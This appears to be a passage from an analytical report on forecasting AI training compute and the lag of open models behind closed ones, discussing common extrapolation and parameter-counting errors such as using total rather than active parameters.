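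*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) forecasts capability instead of compute. Dborin measured how many months open models trailed closed ones on Artificial Analysis's index, fitted a straight line and extended it until the gap reached zero on 3 December 2026. Despite the title, Dborin doubted the result. Across 18 benchmarks, the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and much of the improvement on the main index came from coding.

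Evidence from autumn 2026 supports that doubt. In September, Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In October, it found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A gap near zero in early December would therefore be surprising. Even if open models did catch up, they could do so without setting a new compute record.

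### Errors that spoil a forecast

Extrapolating from Llama 3.1 405B produces the largest errors. The record grew 4.6-fold a year up to that model's release. Continuing at that rate would have given 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for November 2026, about 35 times the actual record. It would give 7.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027, and a run of that size would cost about 9 to 17 billion dollars at the rental prices used earlier for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Llama 3.1 405B is better used as the minimum that a new run has to exceed.

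Mixing the two series causes a less obvious error. The 2.25-fold growth rate describes the strongest open models after their compute had fallen sharply. Applying it to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest run, gives 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the end of 2027, more than 16 times the projection from V4-Pro.

Total parameters are especially misleading for future models because reports usually give no other figure. Using ByteDance's 10 trillion total parameters as N in 6ND, with 33 trillion tokens, gives 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 27 times the estimate based on K3's proportion of active parameters.

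Early estimates of active parameters can also be wrong. Soon after Moonshot AI announced K3, the newsletter Latent Space relayed readers' observation that each token uses 16 of 896 experts, or less than 2%. Applying that share to all 2.8 trillion parameters gives 50 billion active parameters, but Moonshot lists 104 billion. The first figure is too low because every token also uses parameters that the router doesn't select, including attention and two shared experts. Using it would roughly halve the estimate of K3's training compute and every projection based on that estimate. It therefore helps to record the date and inputs of each estimate, so that it can be recalculated when an input is revised.
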